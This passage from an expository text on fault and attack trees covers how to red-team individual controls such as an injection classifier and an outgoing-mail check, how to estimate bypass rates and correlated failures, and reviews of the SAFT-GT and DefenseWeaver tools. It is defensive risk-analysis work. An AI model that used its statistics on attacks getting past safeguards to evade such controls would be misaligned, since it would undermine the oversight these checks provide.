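A tester gets direct access to one control and attacks it repeatedly, without first defeating the others. The tree shows which controls to test first, such as one where several paths meet, the only barrier on a path, or two that supposedly back each other up. The tester records the result on the tree with a label for the strength of the evidence, ranging from "assumed" to "regression-tested" (the control has passed on several versions of the system).

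Suppose the classifier lets 15% of attacks through, a figure Schneider uses for illustration. A test with 50 attacks would typically give a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 25%, while 300 attacks would narrow it to between 11% and 19%. The 50-attack estimate may be enough for a leaf that hardly affects the top event, but not for a control that three paths depend on. The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded also makes mistakes. If it counts 5% of blocked attacks as successes, a control that actually lets 1% through will appear to let about 6% through.

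Schneider warns against multiplying the rates at which attacks get past successive controls, because the same attack may defeat several of them. Suppose testers send the same 200 attacks to the classifier and to the check on outgoing mail, and 30 get past each. Multiplying the two 15% rates gives 2.25%, but if 24 attacks get past both, the combined rate is 12%. On the tree, the first leaf gets 30/200, and the second gets 24/30, the rate given that the first control has failed. To measure that second rate, testers have to send the attacks that got past the first control to the second.

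Testing a control with direct access doesn't show whether an attack can reach it, so Schneider also recommends testing the most dangerous paths from end to end. The numbers also apply only to the attacks tested, as CAISI's results with old and new injections showed.

### Simulated failures as new branches

Simulation can supply branches for a tree as well as numbers. For example, the combination of events behind some of the near-collisions Lee and colleagues simulated could become an AND gate in a fault tree. But the recording of a simulated failure contains many conditions, and the analyst has to find out which of them contributed to the failure.

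Suppose a simulated car hits a pedestrian in a run with rain, glare and a parked van. The analyst removes the rain and runs the scenario again. The car still crashes, so the analyst leaves the rain out. Without the glare, the car stops in time, so the analyst puts the glare back. Removing the van also prevents the crash. "Glare AND van" is therefore a minimal cut set, and it becomes a branch of the tree.

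The analyst must leave the rain out while testing the glare. If either rain or glare is enough to cause a crash when the van is there, removing only one of them won't prevent it, so neither will seem to matter. Removing the glare first would instead have produced the branch "rain AND van", so the analyst should repeat the procedure in different orders. The procedure also requires that removing a condition never causes a crash. Trees with only AND and OR gates rely on the same assumption, but real software may not satisfy it.

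A fault tree can also improve the simulation. In the importance-sampling example, a tree with a branch for fallen loads would have prompted the analyst to make both fallen loads and fog more common in the simulator.

### Updating the model while the system runs

A risk model can also take into account the current state of the system it describes. ReSonAte, a 2021 framework for systems with learned components, does this with bow-tie diagrams, which show a hazard in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and barriers on the lines between them. In ReSonAte, the chance that a barrier holds depends on the current state of the system and its surroundings, so the framework recalculates the risk as that state changes.

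The two detectors in the section on Bayesian networks show why this is useful. The probability that both miss a pedestrian is 0.04 in glare but only one in a million otherwise. The car can slow down in glare and drive normally the rest of the time, but only if the engineers knew that glare matters and the car can recognise it.

In *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026) update the branches themselves. Their toolchain, SAFT-GT, is for self-adaptive systems, which change their own configuration while running. Their example is a drone that can switch from a mission mode to a safety mode, and the top event is the drone crashing into a person.

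An expert first draws a fault tree and marks the events that an attacker could also cause. For the event "Messages get lost", for example, the expert specifies that the attacker needs a vulnerability with a high impact on availability. Whenever the drone changes its configuration, SAFT-GT reads which programs are running, how they exchange data and which software libraries they use. It looks these up in a public database of known vulnerabilities, builds small attack trees from the matches, and attaches them to the marked events whose conditions they meet.

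In a test, the tool found 77 known vulnerabilities and turned a fault tree with 33 nodes into an attack-fault tree with 1,845. A full run took about 15 minutes, most of it spent searching the database and identifying the libraries. Building and analysing the largest tree took 25 seconds of that. However, 32 of the 77 vulnerabilities came from a text search that is more likely to produce false matches. Pekaric and colleagues kept these 32 to show that the tool could handle a very large tree.

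SAFT-GT then calculates the mean time until the top event. For each vulnerability, it takes a published estimate of the probability that attackers will exploit it, called the EPSS score. It assumes that this probability builds up over 30 days at a constant rate:

rate = −ln(1 − score) / 30 days.

A score of 0.1 gives a rate of 0.0035 per day, or a mean time of 285 days. If a second vulnerability with the same score appears under the same OR gate, the rates add and the mean time falls to 142 days.

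The score is for attacks anywhere in the world, so 285 days is not a forecast for this drone. Pekaric and colleagues therefore recommend using the result only to compare configurations. However, they write that a falling mean time indicates a more secure state, when it means that the top event is likely to happen sooner. A drone planner that followed this literally would choose the more dangerous configuration. Their printed example also uses the 0.7 probability of a damaged rotor as a rate. If the unit is per second, as for the attack rates, the rotor breaks after 1.4 seconds on average, too soon for any vulnerability to visibly change the result.

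SAFT-GT covers only known vulnerabilities and has no attacker profiles. A patch removes a vulnerability from the tree, but the tree has no separate way to represent other defenses, such as a filter in front of a vulnerable program. The tool rebuilds the tree when the software or the database changes, but not when operating conditions such as sunlight change, so it does not replace a model like ReSonAte's. Seven researchers discussed it in a two-hour workshop without trying it themselves. Six rated the overall approach relevant or very relevant, but six were neutral about whether it was applicable.

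### Trees drafted by language models

SAFT-GT cannot generate an attack that is missing from the database, but a language model can. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2026) describes DefenseWeaver, which drafts attack trees for car components. TARA is the threat analysis and risk assessment that a United Nations regulation requires car makers to carry out.

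The user describes the components and their connections, and chooses the attacker's goal and entry points. An ordinary search program finds every route from the entry points to the goal. A language model then writes a small tree for each component on a route, based on its hardware and software versions. A second model joins the small trees and sends back any that don't fit together, and a third rates how feasible each attack is. Dividing the work keeps each model's input short.

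Yang and colleagues tried the tool on components from four cars. Two of the cars had the same route from the entertainment system through a gateway to the unit that controls the doors. One gateway ran an old encryption library with a known flaw, while the other had a newer version but an exposed debugging port. The tool proposed a different attack for each, and the researchers carried out both. They confirmed 11 attack paths across the four cars by breaking into the components, and the manufacturers have since fixed the weaknesses. The researchers do not report how many of the proposed paths failed, so the share of correct paths is unknown.

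They also asked seven security experts to draw trees for these four components and for a drone and a ship's navigation system. The experts then rated the tool's trees and each other's from 1 to 4, without knowing that a language model had written some of them.

| Average rating | DefenseWeaver | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Paths are reasonable | 3.62 | 3.43 |
| Paths do not repeat each other | 3.67 | 3.70 |
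| Unexpected attack methods | 2.73 | 1.33 |
| Level of detail | 3.88 | 2.74 |
| Use of the system's actual configuration | 3.71 | 2.58 |
| Minutes per tree | 0.43 | 36.12 |

The first row comes closest to measuring accuracy, and the tool and the experts score almost equally on it. The tool's large leads are on criteria that suit a language model. A tree gets full marks for detail if it names techniques and specific vulnerabilities, and for configuration if it uses 80% of the information in the system model, even if this doesn't improve the analysis. Yang and colleagues write that the tool scored at least as well as the experts on every criterion for all six systems, but their detailed results show that it repeated itself more than the experts did for three of them.

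No criterion measures missing attacks. Yang and colleagues did check the drone and ship trees against published research, and the tool found all four attacks reported there, but the model's training data may have included descriptions of those attacks. Yang and colleagues also note that the seventh expert's trees added nothing to those of the other six. A single tree combining all the experts' ideas would therefore have been a harder comparison for the tool than the average expert's trees, and closer to Schneier's advice that analysts pass a tree around.

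Companies have used the tool to generate more than 8,200 trees, which would take about 4,900 hours at the experts' speed. Yang and colleagues report a 98.8% time saving, but this covers only drafting. If someone spends ten minutes checking each tree, the saving falls to about 71%.

### What faster redrawing can fix

Critics often call trees static, which can mean that a tree describes an outdated version of the software. SAFT-GT largely solves that problem, at least for known vulnerabilities. Language models can also extend the list of steps, if someone tests their suggestions.

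Redrawing the tree also helps a defender during an attack. In the customer-records tree, the top event has probability 0.235 at the start. Once the company knows that the injection has worked, that leaf's probability becomes 1 and the top event's rises to 0.55. If the company then blocks the data from leaving, the top event's probability falls to 0.1, the chance of a stolen password. This helps only if the company notices each step and recalculates before the attacker takes the next one. A complete SAFT-GT run takes 15 minutes, while a software agent may need only seconds to act again.

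Redrawing the tree cannot replace a strategy before the attack, because predicting what an adaptive attacker will gain requires the tree as it would look after every possible series of results. Those redrawn trees are the states of the Markov decision process described earlier. Faster software processes each one in less time but doesn't reduce their number.

Generated trees also become too large to review. Spending ten seconds on each of the 1,845 nodes in SAFT-GT's largest tree would take about five hours, while the tool can produce a new version every 15 minutes. Reviewers who looked only at the differences between versions would be unlikely to notice a branch that had been missing from the start.

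Both tools rely on people to choose the top event. An expert writes SAFT-GT's fault trees, and DefenseWeaver's users supply the attacker's goal, a step that Yang and colleagues hope to automate. If the list of harms leaves out other companies' systems, neither tool will include an attack like the one on Hugging Face, however often it redraws the trees.
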